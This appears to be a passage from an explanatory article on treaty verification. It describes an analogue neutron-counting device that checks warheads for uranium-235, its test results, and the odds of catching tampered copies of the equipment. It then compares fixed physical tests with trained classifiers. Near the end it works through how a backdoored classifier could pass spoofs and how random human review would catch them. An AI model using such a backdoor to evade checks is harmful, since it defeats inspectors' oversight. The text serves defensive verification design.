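Kowitt and colleagues try to make the instrument simple enough to inspect directly. Their system uses about 500 components, such as resistors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size, and has no software or digital chips. An inspector can X-ray each component or cut it open. The features on a modern chip are too small for this. Only 15 of the components handle the raw signal that might reveal a warhead's design.

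A pulsed source sends neutrons through the object towards a detector. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, which arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds, and again between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has such an absorption peak. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The second count guards against a fake made of a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies.

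In the test, a foil of 91.7% enriched uranium represented the genuine object and a plate of depleted uranium represented the fake. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the foil and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the plate, a difference of about six times the combined uncertainty. The foil's ratio hardly changed between two days of measurement.

The two materials were very different. If a better fake had a ratio halfway between theirs, inspectors would need about four times as many neutron counts to be equally confident. The neutron source was also unstable. On one day, count rates for identical set-ups varied by more than 15%, and Kowitt and colleagues left that day's data out of the main result. They did not test plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

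An inspector can check only some parts of the system. Kowitt and colleagues did not establish how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source, and someone could tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping. The system also needs a genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps one drawn at random from deployed missiles.

For tampering with the equipment, they suggest that the inspecting side supply n copies, of which the host takes apart all but two. If two copies contain a hidden device, the chance that exactly those two survive is

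2 / [n(n − 1)],

or about 2% for ten copies. A single altered copy has a 20% chance of surviving, so the two sides would also have to compare the remaining copies.

### A fixed test or a trained classifier

For a small number of valuable objects, a fixed physical test has clear advantages over a classifier. It has no training data to poison, and both sides can agree on the threshold in advance and calculate the error rates from known physics. But each test checks only one property. The neutron ratio measures uranium-235, so inspectors would need other measurements to check an object's shape, and they would have to alter the circuit to look for another material. Many applications have no such test. For example, no known physical quantity separates every synthetic voice from every human one.

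Classifiers are more useful where there is too much material for people to examine. Shoman and colleagues hope models of a nuclear plant's normal operation could reduce the need for expensive on-site laboratories. They intend the models to help inspectors rather than replace them. Cankaya expects an AI treaty to require screening millions of computing jobs a day.

If the classifier only decides what people look at first, a false alarm leads to a review instead of an accusation. A missed spoof is still dangerous, because nobody looks at it. The checker can reduce this danger by also reviewing a random sample of the inputs that the classifier accepts. Suppose a backdoor lets through 100 spoofs a day among 10,000 accepted inputs, and reviewers check 50 of those inputs at random each day. The reviewers have about a 39% chance of picking at least one spoof on the first day and a 97% chance within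 a week. If the adversary needs only one spoof to get through and sends only one, the reviewers have a 0.5% chance of picking it.

Reviewers also need evidence from outside the data that the adversary supplied. A reviewer who sees only the same forged readings as the classifier may make the same mistake, but one who can visit the plant or measure the object again may not. Even a confirmed mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya notes that a stray cosmic ray or a software error can also make a hash fail to match, and that a cheater could use this as an excuse. The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand which further checks follow an alarm and how those checks would distinguish a fault from cheating.
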